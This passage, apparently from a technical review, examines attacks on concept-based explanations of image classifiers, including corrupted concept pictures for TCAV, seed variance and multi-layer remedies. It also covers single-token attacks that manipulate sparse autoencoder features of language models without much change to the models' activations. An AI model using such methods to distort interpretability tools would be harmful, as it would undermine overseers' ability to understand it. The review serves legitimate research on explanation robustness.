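| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

They conclude that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker. The table supports this for the two shallower layers, especially mixed3b, but in the two deeper ones random noise made no difference beyond the margin of error. The attacks lowered the score substantially in every layer. This is direct evidence against the premise that deeper features change little when an image changes in small, meaningless ways, although the premise may hold for random noise.

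A second version of the attack adds a false association. Brown and Kvinge altered photographs of corgis so that their activations moved towards the average for honeycomb textures. Corgis then appeared important to the class "honeycomb" throughout the network. The attack doesn't require access to the network being explained. Striped pictures altered for GoogLeNet also lowered the scores in MobileNetV2, another convolutional network, and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer.

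The effect varied by concept, class and layer. For instance, the score for "scaly" on green snakes barely fell in mixed3b but fell much more in mixed4a. Visual inspection may not reveal the attack, because images synthesised to match the altered directions still resembled the original concepts, apart from odd colours.

An attacker has to replace the concept pictures, which is harder than submitting an altered photograph to a classifier. But people reuse collections of concept pictures, so one corrupted collection could distort the explanation of every class they test with it.

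### Variation without an attacker

The direction also depends on the pictures that do not show the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, analysed the version that subtracts one average from the other. If the concept pictures have mean activation $\mu_C$ and covariance $\Sigma_C$, and the other pictures have $\mu_N$ and $\Sigma_N$, the direction $v$ has

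$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

where $n_C$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of pictures. Using more pictures reduces the random variation, but it doesn't remove the dependence on $\mu_N$. Random photographs of landscapes and random photographs of fabrics would give different directions for "striped", however many of each one collected.

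Schnoor and colleagues also constructed directions that push the concept scores of chosen classes towards a chosen sign, and demonstrated this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They manipulated the direction itself, so the result is a worst case, and a plausible set of pictures might not produce such a direction.

Concept directions can also vary widely with the random seed. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, computed directions with 50 random seeds, using random vectors as the examples without the concept. When they used VGG16's direction for "tail" to retrieve cat pictures, it found between 18 and 86 per cent of them, depending only on the seed. They narrowed the range to between 62 and 90 per cent by making small changes to the inputs that push the two sets of examples further apart, and by averaging several linear classifiers.

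More examples may not stabilise the TCAV score even if they stabilise the direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the derivative shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but the variance of the score may not shrink when some derivatives are zero. This is because the score depends only on the derivatives' signs. If the derivative is 0.001 for every zebra photograph, the score is 1. A slightly different set of random pictures could change all the derivatives to −0.001 and the score to 0.

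*α-TCAV* (2026) therefore replaces these yes-or-no votes with a smooth score. For example, an S-shaped curve such as $1/(1 + e^{-10D})$, where $D$ is the derivative, would give 0.5025 and 0.4975 in the two cases, both close to neutral. This prevents large jumps in the score when a tiny derivative changes sign, but it wouldn't stop an attack that changes the derivatives substantially.

### Combining directions from several layers

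*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) attacks the concept "dotted" by moving its pictures towards "striped" in mixed5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet. The attack raised the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52, close to neutral, to 0.96. Someone reading the second score would conclude that dots strongly support the label "zebra".

Their remedy combines a concept's directions from many layers. It compresses the direction from each layer, trains a network to align the compressed versions, merges them into one and converts the result back into a direction for each layer. The table compares the scores before and after the same attack.

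| | Original method, before | Original method, after | Combined direction, before | Combined direction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Average over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The combined direction prevented the false result in mixed5a, but the average over all layers still rose by 0.16, more than the 0.11 rise in the attacked layer. Fusing the layers appears to spread some of the damage to layers that the attack didn't target. The comparison covers only one concept, one class and one target layer, and the attack wasn't designed to fool the combined direction.

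The method also makes scores more consistent across layers. The standard deviation of the scores for "dotted" on zebras fell from 0.218 to 0.019. The training directly penalises differences between layers, so this consistency is not independent evidence of reliability. Some of those differences may be real, since a network can respond to dots in an early layer without using them later.

### Regions instead of directions

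The most favourable result for concept-based explanations comes from *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), which represents a concept as a region of a layer's activations rather than a direction. A non-linear classifier is trained to mark out the region where the concept is usually present. A class's score for the concept is the fraction of that class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

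They tested this on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, with four concepts (loops, curves, vertical lines and horizontal lines). Each digit's features are known, so they could correlate the scores with the true proportions. They then altered test images by up to 0.1 per pixel, about 25 steps out of 255, to change the network's prediction as much as possible. The correlation was 0.99 with no altered images, 0.97 when half were altered and 0.90 when all were.

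A second test placed birds from photographs onto new backgrounds. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.86 on the original photographs. TCAV's correlation on the original photographs was only 0.52.

These results show that the scores still reflected which concepts were present, but the test was easier than Brown and Kvinge's attack. Crabbé and van der Schaar altered the images being explained, not the concept examples. They chose changes that targeted the prediction rather than the explanation, so changes that targeted the concept regions might distort the scores more.

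The correlation can also stay high when the scores change greatly. If every score of 1 fell to 0.6 and every score of 0 rose to 0.4, the correlation with the true proportions would still be perfect.

The method measures whether a class's images show a concept in the layer's activations. It doesn't use the gradient of the logit, so it leaves out the concept's effect on the prediction, which TCAV is meant to explain. If most zebra photographs contained grass, "grass" could get a high score even if it had no effect on the network's choice of label.

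### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders do not need pictures chosen to represent a concept, so they can't be attacked through those pictures. But their features can still change when the input is perturbed. In the most direct test, which used language models, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added one token (a word or part of a word) and compared the features that were active before and after. Some attacks were meant only to change the features, and others to make them resemble those of an unrelated text.

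They tested autoencoders for three language models and found that such changes could manipulate the features in most settings without notably affecting the language model's own activations. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap between the active features of two unrelated texts. The autoencoder therefore seems to add fragility beyond that of the network it explains.

One likely cause is the rule that decides which features are active. Some of the autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Suppose one keeps the top two of four features, whose strengths are 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.2. If the second falls to 3.0 and the third rises to 3.1, the third replaces the second. Half of the explanation has changed, although no strength moved by more than 0.1. A count of shared features can exaggerate a small change, as top-k overlap can for pixels, but a person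 who reads the list of active features sees the same abrupt replacement.

Replacing a token also differs from making an imperceptible change to an image. Most of the texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, and changing "good" to "bad" in a short review reverses its meaning, so the features should change too. Li and colleagues assume that texts differing by one token have similar meanings, which is often reasonable but not always true.

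*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features of ImageNet photographs and tested them on new photographs, pencil sketches and artistic renditions. The features remained useful for classifying these images, but a classifier can reach the right label even if many individual features have switched on or off. Klotz and colleagues changed one visible attribute at a time and expected a good feature to respond. Neither experiment searched for imperceptible changes that would alter the features.

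### Differences from the attacks on pixel maps

The deliberate perturbations differ in what they alter, how large the change is and what happens to the prediction.

| Test | What it altered | Size of the change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, pixel maps | The image being explained | Up to 8 of 255 steps per colour value | Same label required |
| Brown and Kvinge, TCAV | The concept pictures | Up to 8 of 255 steps per colour value | Unaffected |
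| Crabbé and van der Schaar, concept regions | The images being explained | Up to about 25 of 255 steps per pixel | The attack tried to change it |
| *ANROT-HELANet*, Grad-CAM | The image being explained | About 13 to 38 of 255 steps | Accuracy fell |
| Li and colleagues, autoencoder features | The text being explained | One token | Not required to stay the same |

None of the layer-based or concept-based tests in the table altered an image to change its explanation while keeping its label fixed. For Grad-CAM, such a test would search for a change of at most 8 steps that moves the highlighted region as far as possible while barely changing the network's output. A fair comparison with a pixel method would also require a separate search for changes that move the pixel method's explanation.

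The attack on TCAV suggests this search could succeed, because changes of 8 steps moved the activations far enough to alter the concept's direction in several layers. But Brown and Kvinge could move the activations of the striped pictures without having to preserve the network's labels for them. An attack on Grad-CAM would also have to keep the logits almost constant, which may be considerably harder.
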